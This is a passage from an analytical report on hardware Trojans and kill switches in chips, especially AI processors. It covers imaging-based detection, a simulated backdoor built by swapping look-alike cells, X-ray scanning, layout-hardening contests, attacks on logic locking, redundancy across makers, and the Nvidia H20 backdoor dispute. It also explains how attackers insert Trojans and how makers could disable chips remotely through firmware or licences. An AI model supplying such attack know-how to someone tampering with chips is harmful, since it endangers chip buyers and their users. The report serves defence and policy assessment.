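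To test how this affects detection, they compared every picture of one cell type with the reference pattern of its look-alike, as if someone had swapped the two. At 28 nm, their program missed a large share of the swaps for the five identical pairs. It did much better from the sixth pair onwards, even though that pair scored 0.99.

On the original test, the new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first program had missed, so those misses were avoidable. It also reduced the false alarms for replaced cells at 28 nm from 343 to 91, but at 65 nm it raised more than 5,000 because it mistook bright specks in the images for vias. However, Moos had chosen the replacements at random, and evidently none of them was an identical pair. Gohil's team had found that random selection was also a weakness in research on logic tests, where detection rates fell sharply once an attacker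 chose the Trojan's location.

Such an attacker has few cells to choose from, because a swap is invisible only where the design already uses one of the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. Those types account for about 9,600 cells on the 28 nm chip, or 0.7 percent of the total.

Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common in newer processes, whose cells have a more regular structure. This is plausible, but they studied only one library for each process, and the average score hardly changed between 90 and 40 nm. They also cite another group's study, which found no identical via patterns in a 55 nm library. A different 28 nm library might have more identical pairs or none.

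The cells look identical only in this kind of picture. Two cells that compute different functions must differ physically in their wiring, transistors or dopants. Dorschel's team expects that exposing the lowest metal layer would help distinguish some similar pairs, such as an inverter and a NOR gate at 40 nm, but would show little or no difference between the XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nm. Pictures that reveal dopants could distinguish more pairs, but they are much harder to produce for a whole chip.

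Designers can avoid the problem more easily by not using these cells. In a trial at 28 nm, the team told the design software to leave out all nine types. The chip's area grew by 0.013 percent, and timing and power changed by less than 0.05 percent. Designers have to exclude both cells in a look-alike pair. An attacker can still insert either one, since both are in the foundry's library, but the design then contains no cell that it could be mistaken for. Checking a 28 nm library takes about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of human review. This has to be done before the layout is finished, so it can't help someone inspecting a chip that already contains look-alike cells.

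### A backdoor made from two swapped cells

Dorschel and colleagues built a backdoor into the Ibex processor to show that the swaps can be dangerous. They produced complete layouts at 65 and 28 nm from the same cell libraries, then swapped XOR and XNOR gates in three places on the 65 nm version and inverters and buffers in two places on the 28 nm version. The changed cells belong to the circuit that decides whether a program may perform a privileged operation, and after the swap the circuit always grants permission. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the checks on the software that starts the machine.

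The swapped cells connect to the lowest wires at the same points, so no wire had to move. The researchers checked their designs in simulation and didn't manufacture the altered chips. Their claim that the backdoor is invisible relies on pictures of the same cell types on other chips, which is reasonable because a cell has the same design wherever it appears. At 65 nm, though, no pair scored exactly 1, so a careful inspector might notice.

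Because this backdoor has no trigger, it is much easier to find by testing than by imaging. Every program always has full privileges, so a single attempt at a forbidden operation would reveal it. An ordinary production test might also reveal it. The test patterns come from the clean netlist, and a buffer in place of an inverter always gives the wrong value. The chip should fail as soon as a pattern carries that value to a point the tester can read, unless the second swap happens to cancel the error or the tester is dishonest. Dorschel and colleagues expect such swaps to be hard to detect with many functional tests, but that seems doubtful for this version.

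They acknowledge that a backdoor with a trigger would need many more replacements. These swaps only invert signals in existing circuits, whereas a long trigger normally needs extra gates, which an inspector could find. A swap that disabled the chip outright would show up in the chip's first test, as would a doping change that did the same. The privilege backdoor could still serve as a kill switch if it got through testing.

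### Photographing a whole AI chip

The examined area on each of the four test chips was between 1 and 2 mm², while a large AI chip can cover about 800 mm². At 5 nm per pixel, one square millimetre takes 40 billion pixels, and an 800 mm² chip takes 32 trillion. A microscope that records ten million pixels per second would need 37 days to image a single layer of that chip. A 10 percent overlap between neighbouring images raises that to about 46 days.

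Photographing the transistors and 15 metal layers at the same resolution would take 16 times as long as photographing one layer, or more than a year and a half without the overlap. An inspector could save time by using larger pixels for the upper wires, which are thicker. The smallest features may need smaller pixels, and halving the pixel width quadruples the time.

Puschner's team worked much more slowly than this estimate assumes. They needed 36 hours for 0.96 mm² at 28 nm, and at that rate 800 mm² would take nearly three and a half years. Several microscopes could share the job, each photographing a different region of its own copy of the chip, but this works only if all the copies carry the same change. A government that cared enough about one chip could probably afford the extra microscopes and copies.

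The analysis can also be split easily among many computers. At the speed of the 28 nm test, checking 34 billion gates, roughly the number on Nvidia's Rubin, would take about 93,000 hours on one computer or four days on a thousand. The false alarms are harder to deal with, since the original program's error rate at 28 nm would produce about 8 million of them on a chip that size.

These estimates also assume that the method works as well on the newest chips as it does at 28 nm. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, an SEM can resolve details of a few nanometres, so it can in principle show the transistors and wires of a current chip. Telling the cells apart reliably also depends on the cell library and how the sample is prepared, and Puschner's and Dorschel's teams did not test the method below 28 nm.

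### The chips that nobody opened

The inspector destroys the chip to image it and has to infer from it whether the others were changed. If the attacker changed the only set of masks, every chip contains the Trojan, so opening one is enough. A more careful attacker at the foundry could make a second set of masks and use it for only a few wafers.

Suppose a share p of a large batch is altered and the inspector opens n chips chosen at random. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 percent chance of opening at least one altered chip, the inspector needs

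n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which gives:

| Share of the batch that is altered | Chips to destroy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of chips to open falls slightly for small batches. If ten chips in a batch of 1,000 are altered, the inspector has to open 258, and there is still a 5 percent chance that all ten are among the 742 left to use. Photographing one layer of 299 large chips, at 37 days per chip, would take 30 years of microscope time.

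The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every altered chip. If the inspection missed half of them at random, the number of chips to open for a 1 percent share would double to 598. Dust causes random misses because it falls in different places on different chips. But a look-alike cell that is invisible on one chip is invisible on all of them, so opening more chips won't reveal it.

The sample also has to be random. A foundry that knows which chips the inspector will open, or supplies the sample itself, can make sure those chips are clean. If the inspector recorded the power use of the sampled chips before opening them, the recordings can serve as the fingerprint that Agrawal's team proposed for screening the rest of the batch.

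### X-rays instead of grinding

X-rays can pass through the wiring and the transistors, so they can record every layer of a chip without removing any. No existing X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show the smallest wires sharply, so a technique called ptychography replaces the lens with computation. It needs coherent X-rays, whose waves are in step like those of a laser. The beam illuminates a small spot on the sample, and a detector records the pattern in which the X-rays scatter. The stage then moves the sample by less than the width of the beam, so that neighbouring spots overlap and each part of the sample contributes to several patterns. A program searches for the structure that best fits all of them. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image, as in a hospital CT scan.

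Levi and Aeppli describe an early demonstration, published in 2017. Their team bought an Intel Pentium processor, made in a 22 nm process, for about 50 dollars and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide. They lit the cylinder with spots 2 micrometres across, with a detector about 7 metres away, and reconstructed its wiring at a resolution of about 15 nm.

The method remained at roughly that resolution for years. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute then found that the X-ray beam was wobbling slightly, which blurred long exposures. They switched to many short exposures at each spot and used the differences between them to track the beam. The program then combined only the exposures in which the beam had been in the same position. In 2024 this gave a world-record resolution of 4 nm. Holler (2026), a member of the team, still cited 4 nm as the recent achievement.

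The researchers set the record on a sample less than 5 micrometres wide, which they had to cut out of a chip with an ion beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a sample that wide contains at most about 2,000. X-rays can therefore resolve the details of a modern chip, but they aren't yet a way to inspect a whole one.

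The X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres, so they can't cross a chip 10 millimetres wide from edge to edge. Laminography makes it possible to scan a whole chip by holding it at an angle to the beam and rotating it about an axis perpendicular to its surface, which keeps the X-rays' path through it short. Levi and Aeppli call the technique non-destructive because the circuits stay intact. But the chip still has to be taken out of its package and, according to the technology site Hexus, polished to a thickness of 20 micrometres. A buyer who wanted to use it afterwards would need to know that it had survived both the polishing and the radiation.

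*Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of laminography on a 16 nm chip. A coarse scan at 500 nm resolution covered a square 0.3 millimetres wide in 30 hours. A fine scan at 19 nm resolution covered a circle 40 micrometres wide in 60 hours. The team extracted the pattern of the lowest metal layer from the fine scan and confirmed, for part of the image, that the wires were connected as in the layout.

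They also tested whether a program could find a mismatch. As in Puschner's experiment, they altered the layout rather than the chip, replacing a small part of the lowest metal layer with a false pattern. The program found the false pattern and could also detect places where metal was missing. They don't report how many subtle changes the program would miss or how often it would flag a clean area, so the test demonstrates the method but doesn't establish a detection rate. The method does address a gap in pictures taken from underneath, which show the cells but not the wires above them.

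X-rays might also help detect doping changes. Holler and colleagues say the same microscope can detect trace elements used for doping from the characteristic X-rays they emit, which helps identify a transistor's type. They propose this as an application but give no results for it.

Speed is the largest obstacle. An 800 mm² chip has the area of about 640,000 of the fine scans, which would take some 4,400 years at 60 hours each. The chip is also too large for the instrument, which can scan at most 1.2 by 1.2 centimetres, or 144 mm².

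Brighter X-ray sources would reduce the scanning time. Holler and colleagues calculated that a series of improvements could increase the usable X-rays by a factor of 10,000, and expected this to allow one square millimetre to be scanned at 50 nm in less than 30 hours. Even at that speed, an 800 mm² chip could take up to 2.7 years, and a resolution of 50 nm is too coarse for the finest wires. Levi and Aeppli estimate that scanning one square centimetre at 250 nm would take less than 30 hours. An 800 mm² chip would then take at most ten days, but the image would show only the larger structures in the upper layers.

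Levi and Aeppli's measurements don't support their 2022 prediction for a large chip at full resolution. They expected that improvements over the next few years should make it possible to map entire chips within hours, and that no flaw or "fiendish trick" would be able to hide. Some of the expected improvements have since been made. The Swiss Light Source, where the team works, has completed an upgrade, and Holler describes entirely new optics for the equipment used in these experiments. Physics Today reported that the upgrade could in theory shorten the 40-hour scan to one hour. If laminography also became 40 times faster, the fine scan of an 800 mm² chip would still take more than a century.

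The Swiss Light Source is a synchrotron, a large machine that produces X-rays by using magnets to bend the path of electrons moving at almost the speed of light. Few chip buyers have access to one. Smaller laboratory scanners exist, but commercial models typically have a resolution of 300 nm to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). The laboratory scanner presented in that paper can show 160 nm features on a chip and is much faster than an earlier version, which needed about 240 hours for the same region. Chips can also be photographed through the silicon with infrared light, but Dorschel and colleagues note that this too has limited resolution.

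A laboratory scanner therefore can't check the smallest cells and wires, which are only tens of nanometres apart in the newest processors. It could still help detect the cruder attacks that Sisejkovic's team described, in which an assembly worker hides an antenna or extra hardware in the package. Those parts would be many micrometres across, and the buyer could look for them without opening the chip.

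## How can chips be designed and bought to limit what a hidden function can do?

A chip company or buyer can limit the damage from a Trojan without finding it, by making it harder to insert, harder to trigger, or less harmful once active. The most dependable measure against a kill switch is to have chips from several makers ready to do the same job, because this works regardless of the Trojan's size or trigger. Attempts to stop a dishonest foundry from inserting a Trojan have had weaker results. In a contest on 7 nm layouts, the attackers estimated that they could insert a Trojan into a hardened layout in 84 percent of attempts.

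### Leaving no room in the layout

A foundry that adds gates to a finished layout needs empty space for them and free tracks for their wires, so designers can try to leave neither. This helps only if the foundry is the suspect and the design has no malicious functions when it reaches the foundry. It does not prevent changes that need no extra space, such as using the wrong dopants or swapping look-alike cells, although designers can avoid using cells that look alike.

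Working logic that a test can check is a better way to fill a chip's empty space than dummy cells, which an attacker can delete. But *Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* (2022) notes that the circuit needs more inputs as the amount of filling grows, and that the method works poorly on layouts that are already quite full.

Designers can also close gaps by moving the cells they already have. The rows of a layout consist of small slots called placement sites, and researchers often treat 20 or more connected empty sites as enough room for a Trojan like A2. *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that shifts neighbouring cells sideways into each such gap, and moves them up or down a row if shifting stops helping. The program removed every gap of that size from twelve circuits in a 45 nm process. A combined measure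 of power, speed and area got worse by 0.13 percent on average, whereas some earlier methods raised power use by up to 18 percent.

However, the empty sites are still there, in smaller pieces. *Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* says an attacker can easily undo an earlier method of this kind by shifting the space back. Eslami's team measured success by counting gaps, not by trying to insert Trojans. *TroLLoc* (2024), which combines denser layouts with a technique called logic locking, argues that researchers should test defences by actually inserting Trojans, including after undoing the defence.

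*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) had already suggested that such tests matter. It counted the ways to fit three known attacks into more than 60 layouts of three designs, and found that some existing defences were ineffective.

### Four teams against three attackers

A contest at a 2023 chip-design conference tested layout defences this way. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 teams registered and four, with 23 designers between them, got past the qualifying round. Three experts played the dishonest foundry. The defenders worked an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080.

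Each team had to protect six encryption and hashing circuits of 9,708 to 263,618 cells each, laid out in a 7 nm process that universities use for research. The teams could rearrange a layout freely as long as the circuit still computed the same results, ran at the required speed and followed the process's design rules, such as those on wire spacing. The organisers banned the use of filler cells because they considered it too trivial a defence.

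The attackers received the protected layouts, the timing limits and a list of the flip-flops that held sensitive data. A real attacker might have to work out the timing limits and the list. The attackers prepared 36 Trojans, six for each circuit, that leaked data, corrupted it or wasted power. Each Trojan needed only 25 to 46 extra cells.

All four teams shrank the chip's outline and shifted cells to break up the remaining gaps. Three also inserted buffers, which take up space without affecting the result. The winning team automated much of its search for good software settings. Another team added locked logic and sent some wires on detours through the upper layers to use up free tracks.

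The organisers based half of the score on power, speed and area, a quarter on how much space and how many tracks remained free, and a quarter on how well the insertion attempts went. Lower scores are better, and an unchanged layout would have scored slightly below 1. Eslami, Knechtel and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Advanced Security Closure of Physical Layouts*, give the final scores:

| Circuit | Fudan | National Tsing Hua | Chinese University of Hong Kong | Xidian |
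|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Camellia | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| MISTY | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| SEED | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| SHA-256 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Average rank | 1.17 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.83 |

The defences did little harm to chip quality. Power use hardly changed and most layouts became smaller, partly because the organisers had deliberately left room for improvement. The main drawback was the labour involved. About half of the 497 layouts that the teams submitted broke at least one of the contest's rules, and all four teams had to fix the last design-rule violations by hand.

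No team filled all the space. The densest protected version of each circuit was between 88 and 95 percent full, short of the 95 percent or more that Perez and Pagliarini had thought necessary.

Like Perez and Pagliarini, the attackers used engineering change orders. They first freed some space by deleting unnecessary buffers and shrinking oversized gates, which undid part of the defence. In their most aggressive mode, the software could also move the circuit's own cells. This mode fitted all 36 Trojans into every protected layout, but nearly always with timing errors or design-rule violations. A foundry probably couldn't manufacture a layout with design-rule violations. In one exception, a Trojan that leaks data went into Fudan's version of the CAST circuit without breaking a design rule, even though the layout had no gap of 20 sites left.

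After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and tried again on the layouts from the three best teams. The table shows how many of the 36 Trojans went in with no violations at all, and the average number of design-rule violations per attempt:

| Layouts from | No violations, contest methods | No violations, improved methods | Average violations, contest methods | Average violations, improved methods |
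|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan | 0 | 9 | 21 | 8 |
| National Tsing Hua | 1 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong | 0 | 4 | 52 | 35 |

The winner's layouts were the easiest to attack without violations using methods their designers had not faced. Knechtel and colleagues say the improved methods reduced attempts with violations by 44 percent, but that figure counts an attempt more than once if it had several kinds of violation. The number of attempts with any violation fell only from 107 to 90 out of 108.

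Fixing the remaining violations by hand makes a much bigger difference. The attackers estimate that they could have produced a flawless layout in about 45 percent of attempts with the contest methods and 84 percent with the improved ones. These figures depend partly on the attackers' judgement of what they could fix. For example, they considered layouts with more than 30 design-rule violations too difficult. The automatic part of each attack took only tens of minutes.

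Nobody manufactured the altered chips, and the attackers did not design their Trojans to escape testing, so a later inspection might have caught some of them. Even so, the contest disproved earlier claims that a full enough layout makes inserting a Trojan impossible. A large processor would be harder to protect. Rubin has about 130,000 times as many gates as the biggest circuit in the contest, and its designers would have to harden all of it, while an attacker needs room for only a few dozen cells in one place. A company could concentrate on the circuits that control clocks and resets, but an attacker could place a single-gate payload there and put the trigger somewhere less crowded.

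### Hiding the circuit from the foundry

Logic locking is meant to stop the foundry from understanding what it is making. Designers insert gates, such as XOR gates, that are each controlled by one bit of a secret key. Someone they trust loads the key after manufacture, and with the wrong key the chip gives wrong results. A foundry without the key can't easily simulate the circuit to find rare signals to use as a trigger. The chip needs tamper-proof memory for the key, which adds cost, and Eslami and colleagues say such memory is not easy to obtain.

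The best-known attack on logic locking needs the locked netlist and one working chip, which a foundry can buy once the product is on sale. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) explains that a SAT solver first finds an input for which two possible keys give different outputs. The attacker applies that input to the working chip and rules out every key that gives a different output from the chip's. The attacker repeats this until all the remaining keys make the circuit behave identically.

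For example, suppose designers lock the circuit a AND b as

f = (a XOR k₁) AND (b XOR k₂)

where the correct key is k₁ = k₂ = 0. If a and b are both 1, the working chip outputs 1. Only the correct key gives that result, so a single query rules out the other three. A long key is therefore no guarantee of security, because each query may eliminate a large share of the possible keys.

*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) describes later schemes that let each query eliminate only one wrong key. Attackers then turned to the circuit's structure. In *Does logic locking work with EDA tools?*, Han, Yasin and Rajendran used the properties of ordinary design software to break every scheme in a family that had resisted query-based attacks.

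*Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) describes several attacks that need only the netlist, so they could be used even by a foundry that wants to alter the first production run and has no working chip to query. Some schemes use selectors that choose between a real wire and a false one, and a machine-learning attack called MuxLink identified the real wires with up to 100 percent accuracy. Another attack recognises what a block does, such as addition, without recovering the key, which may be enough for an attacker looking for a place to put a Trojan.

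Locking probably offers even less protection against a kill switch. The clock network is easy to recognise in a layout, and an attacker can stop it without knowing what the circuit computes. Locking can also introduce a weakness. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* found that loading one malicious locking key could expose more than 70 percent of the encryption key in a test circuit.

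Split manufacturing hides wires instead of logic. A foundry with an advanced process makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and a trusted foundry adds the upper wiring. *TetrisLock* (2025) explains that the upper layers usually don't need such an advanced process. The first foundry sees all the cells but not all the connections between them.

Researchers have shown that splitting manufacture between two factories is feasible for digital chips, but *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) cites work showing that simple splitting needs further measures to keep attackers from getting around it. Design software places connected cells close together, so the foundry can guess many of the missing wires. The foundry could also buy a finished chip, photograph the upper layers and alter the next batch. The two factories must also align their layers very precisely, and each can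 blame the other if a chip fails.

It may be more practical to divide the work between chiplets, small chips that sit side by side in one package. A slab of silicon underneath, called an interposer, carries the wires between them. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) suggest having a trusted foundry make the interposer. Interposers with their own logic typically use a 65 or 90 nm process, so a country without an advanced chip factory could produce them. Making the interposer separately hides how the whole system fits together, but the foundry making a chiplet still sees all of that chiplet and could add a kill switch that stops its clock without knowing anything about the interposer.

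### Keeping the trigger from firing

In 2011 Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan proposed measures to prevent digital Trojans from activating. They assumed the design was untrusted, for example because it contained third-party IP. Their measures apply to every unit of a processor, whereas Hicks's BlueChip has to identify suspicious logic before replacing it.

A system can stop a trigger that counts clock cycles by cutting the power to each unit at regular intervals. Suppose testers have run a unit for a million cycles from start-up and seen nothing wrong. If the system resets the unit at least every million cycles, an ordinary counter never gets further than it did during testing. The system has to save the unit's work elsewhere before each reset and restore it afterwards. The defence fails if the Trojan can keep its count in memory that survives without power, or read the date from data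 that passes through the chip.

To stop a trigger that waits for a particular value, trusted circuits scramble the data before the unit receives it. A memory, for example, can store

D XOR R

instead of the data D, where R is a random value that the attacker doesn't know. Applying XOR with R again on the way out restores D. If the attacker sends a 64-bit trigger value, the memory receives something else, and the chance that it happens to be the right value is 1 in 2^64.

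Scrambling is harder when the unit has to calculate with the data. A multiplier can work on a disguised input if the system multiplies one of the inputs by a random number c beforehand and divides the result by c afterwards. For the many operations that have no such method, Waksman and Sethumadhavan suggested running versions of the unit made by different designers and comparing the results.

Scrambling each value doesn't necessarily stop a trigger that responds to a sequence of events, such as reads and writes in a certain order. To disrupt such a trigger, the system can reorder events when their order doesn't matter, or insert dummy events. In simulations with standard benchmark programs, the measures slowed a processor by less than 1 percent on average.

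The measures don't cover Trojans that are always active, or analog triggers like A2. The fastest version of A2's trigger fired after about a tenth of a microsecond, much too quickly for a periodic reset to prevent. Commands to a unit often have to arrive unscrambled, so testers would need to check them separately. A dishonest foundry could also alter the scrambling circuits, since it makes them too.

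Buyers can block some triggers without changing the chip by keeping outside signals from reaching it. A machine with no network connection won't receive the packet that activates King's login backdoor, and a metal enclosure blocks radio signals to an antenna hidden in the package. If the machine needs outside data, a separate computer can discard unsolicited packets and convert files to another format, which may destroy a hidden trigger value. Isolation makes maintenance less convenient and updates slower. It doesn't stop a timer from activating the hidden function, and it may not stop a trigger hidden in, say, a camera image.

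### Different makers and spare parts

If a trigger fires, a system can limit the harm by giving the same work to chips from different makers and comparing the answers. With two chips, it can detect that one is wrong but not which one. With three, it can accept the answer that two agree on and carry on if one chip stops. Boeing's 777 airliner uses three different makes of processor in each main flight computer to protect against accidental design faults in a similar way.

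The comparison circuit must be trustworthy, but it can be tiny. Comparing two 64-bit results takes 64 XOR gates and 63 OR gates, few enough to inspect completely and to make in an old process at a trusted factory. The larger expenses are buying two or three times as many chips and writing software that runs on all of them. Chips of different makes may round numbers differently, so the system has to tolerate small differences, and a Trojan could hide small errors among them. Comparing results also misses Trojans that leak secret keys without changing the result.

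Two copies of a chip from one foundry protect against random defects but not against a Trojan in the masks. Both copies receive the same inputs, so a trigger value activates the Trojan in both at the same time. A payload that corrupts a result makes both chips give the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error, and a kill switch stops both chips.

Suppose that each maker's chip has a 1 percent chance of containing an active kill switch. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both chips have one is 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. For two copies of one altered design, it is still 1 in 100. Even a small shared risk matters. If a tenth of each chip's risk comes from a common supplier, the chance that both fail is

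0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900, which is eleven times the figure for independent makers. The numbers are only illustrative, but different brands often do share suppliers. Nvidia and AMD sell competing AI chips, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes most of them. Two companies may also license the same third-party IP or use the same design software.

If the only concern is a kill switch, the second chip doesn't have to run all the time. A buyer can keep spare machines with chips from another source and switch to them when the main ones fail. This uses less computing power than constant comparison, but the service stops during the changeover. The spares also need working software and regular tests. Spares of the same make are a poor choice because whatever triggered the first set may also trigger them.

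The system can also restrict how an untrusted chip affects other chips. Williams and colleagues describe a trusted interposer with small monitors between the chiplets and the shared memory. Each monitor lets a chiplet read or write only the addresses on an approved list. More advanced monitors also check the messages that keep the chiplets' copies of shared data consistent. On a 64-core system, these slowed programs by about 4 percent on average.

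Such monitors limit spying and tampering better than they limit a kill switch, because a chiplet can still stop working. One version halts the whole system when it detects a forbidden message, so a Trojan in one chiplet could shut down all the others by sending such a message. A simpler monitor that drops the message and returns an error avoids this problem.

### Trusted foundries and anonymous purchases

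A buyer with enough money can choose who makes the chip. The US Defense Department set up its Trusted Foundry programme in 2004 around a contract with IBM, which then had advanced chip factories in the United States. One of the department's agencies, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, accredits companies for steps such as design, mask-making, manufacturing, packaging and testing.

The programme needs an advanced manufacturer willing to take part. In 2015 IBM transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company whose main owner is an Abu Dhabi state fund. GlobalFoundries gave up developing a 7 nm process in 2018. In 2023 the Pentagon gave it a new ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, but its accredited factories can't make chips as advanced as current AI processors. To obtain more advanced chips, the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion in 2024 under the Secure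 Enclave programme.

American policy has also moved beyond a short list of trusted factories. Since about 2020, Pentagon officials have promoted a "zero trust" approach, in which buyers assume any supplier might be dishonest and rely more on evidence about the chips themselves. This would let the military use more commercial factories, but it depends on detection methods that don't yet work reliably on the largest chips. Starting in December 2027, a law passed in 2022 will also restrict federal purchases of products that contain chips from certain Chinese manufacturers, including SMIC.

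A trusted foundry doesn't help against a Trojan that is already in the design, and it could still have a dishonest employee. Whether a foundry counts as trusted also depends on who is buying. An American factory under contract to the Pentagon may reassure the US Air Force but worry a foreign government.

Buying ordinary chips anonymously from general stock is much cheaper and makes it hard for a supplier to target one customer. It doesn't help if every chip of that type contains the Trojan, and a buyer who needs 50,000 AI processors will find it hard to stay anonymous.

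### Chips made for inspection

A chip company can publish its RTL so that outsiders can look for hidden functions. This addresses the threat of an untrusted design if somebody competent reads the code and the chip matches it. Publishing the layout too would give buyers a reference for checking the silicon, but foundries usually keep the details of their cells confidential. Publishing the design also helps a dishonest foundry find the circuits it wants to attack.

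Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American hardware designer, has tried to give ordinary users more control with Precursor, a pocket-sized device for secure communication that uses an FPGA instead of a conventional processor. Users can compile the processor design themselves and vary where its parts end up on the FPGA, so the factory can't know in advance which piece of silicon will handle a secret. The resulting processor is slow, running at only about 100 MHz, and the approach doesn't stop a kill switch that shuts down the whole FPGA.

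In 2023 Huang proposed a way to inspect finished chips that leaves them working. Silicon is opaque to visible light but lets through infrared light with a wavelength of around one micrometre. If a chip is mounted face down with its back exposed, a user can shine infrared light through the silicon and photograph the circuits with a slightly modified digital camera. The equipment costs far less than an electron microscope.

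The infrared pictures show details of roughly a micrometre, enough to identify memories and the outlines of large logic blocks but not individual transistors. Huang therefore combines them with electrical tests. A scan-chain test can check the intended logic, but a Trojan might detect the test and return the expected answers. Huang argues that the extra circuitry needed to fake a thorough test would be large enough to show up in the pictures.

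The argument is weaker for a Trojan that stays dormant during the test, since this may take only one extra gate. On the 28 nm chip Puschner's team examined, one square micrometre holds about 1.5 cells, and on the newest chips it can hold around ten gates. A small trigger could easily go unnoticed in such a picture. The method suits small security chips in older processes better, because their makers can leave the back exposed and publish what the user should see. Large AI processors often have their backs exposed or under a removable lid, but a buyer would have to remove the cooling equipment to photograph them and would have no published layout for comparison.

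## Could AI chips be disabled remotely, and could the buyer tell?

A company can disable AI chips it has already sold, even if they contain no hidden circuit, as long as they run only firmware it has approved and it can get a new version onto them. A buyer can block most such attempts by controlling updates and network connections, but can't prove that a chip contains no kill switch. In the dispute over Nvidia's H20, neither the Chinese government nor Nvidia has published technical evidence that would settle whether the chip has one.

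The suspect here is the company that designed the chip, so its own layout would be a poor reference for finding a switch.

### The H20 dispute

Nvidia developed the H20 chip to comply with American limits on AI chip exports to China. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator demanded documents and an explanation of "backdoor safety risks".

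The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, which they had, but in a bill that Congress hadn't passed. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, a German news article that translates the statement, notes that its editors knew of no confirmation that this technology existed and couldn't tell which experts the regulator meant. Even if Nvidia had developed a way to shut chips down, that wouldn't show that the H20 contained it.

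Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", and it denied in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that they contain kill switches. It offered no firmware code, design files or outside audit to support these claims. The regulator published no test results, although Chinese laboratories could easily obtain H20s. A video of a chip shutting down on command would have badly embarrassed Nvidia, so the lack of one is some evidence against a switch that is easy to find, but much weaker evidence against a well-hidden one.

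Both sides had other interests. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China. The Chinese government wants local companies to buy Chinese chips, and press reports in August 2025 said that officials had urged them to avoid the H20. The argument is now largely in Washington, where Congress is deciding whether exported AI chips must be traceable. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected to adding three chip measures to the American defence bill.

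### How a maker could switch off its own chips

A large AI chip contains small control processors that run firmware to manage its start-up, power and memory. Many makers, including Nvidia, digitally sign this firmware. The maker creates the signature with a private key, and the chip holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. When the chip starts, code built into the silicon checks the signature and blocks firmware that anyone but the maker has written or altered. This protects owners from hackers, but it also prevents them from replacing firmware they distrust.

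A maker could disable certain chips by releasing firmware that checks each chip's serial number against a list and stops if it finds a match. This works only if the owner installs the update or lets the maker's software install it. The maker could make the update hard to refuse by bundling it with urgent security fixes. It could also have the chip permanently store a minimum version number, so that the owner can't go back to older firmware.

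If a chip needs an expiring licence to run, its maker can disable it by not renewing the licence. The licence is a signed message that contains the chip's serial number and an expiry date. If licences last 90 days and the maker issues them at evenly spread times, the average chip fails 45 days after renewals stop and the last one after 90, even if no signal can reach the chips. The chip needs a clock that its owner can't turn back, or it can count its own operating hours. Nvidia already uses licences in a milder way. Its software for sharing one GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip most used for AI) among several virtual machines reduces performance if it can't obtain a licence.

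Fuses are tiny links in a chip that a strong current can permanently alter. Manufacturers use them to switch off defective cores and to sell one design as several products. If a chip can blow its own fuses after it leaves the factory, a firmware command could disable it for good.

These methods are easier than hiding a circuit. As with other malicious firmware, the maker can pick its target long after the sale and leave no trace in the silicon. But the maker needs the owner to install something or renew a licence, whereas a hidden trigger might respond to data the chip has to process anyway.

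Nvidia deliberately restricted the CMP 170HX, a card it introduced in 2021 for cryptocurrency mining. The card uses the same chip design as the A100, a much more expensive AI processor, but Nvidia gave it far less memory and slowed some of the calculations that AI software relies on. A speed test reveals these limits without any need to examine the chip under a microscope. In 2026 outsiders bypassed limits Nvidia had set. An owner with physical access to a chip, plenty of time and a financial motive might also defeat a remote switch, especially one that depends on firmware.

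### Checking where a chip is

A location check reports where a chip is and leaves it running. The most discussed version measures how quickly the chip answers a message. A trusted server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time t, the chip's distance d from the server is limited by

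d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds.

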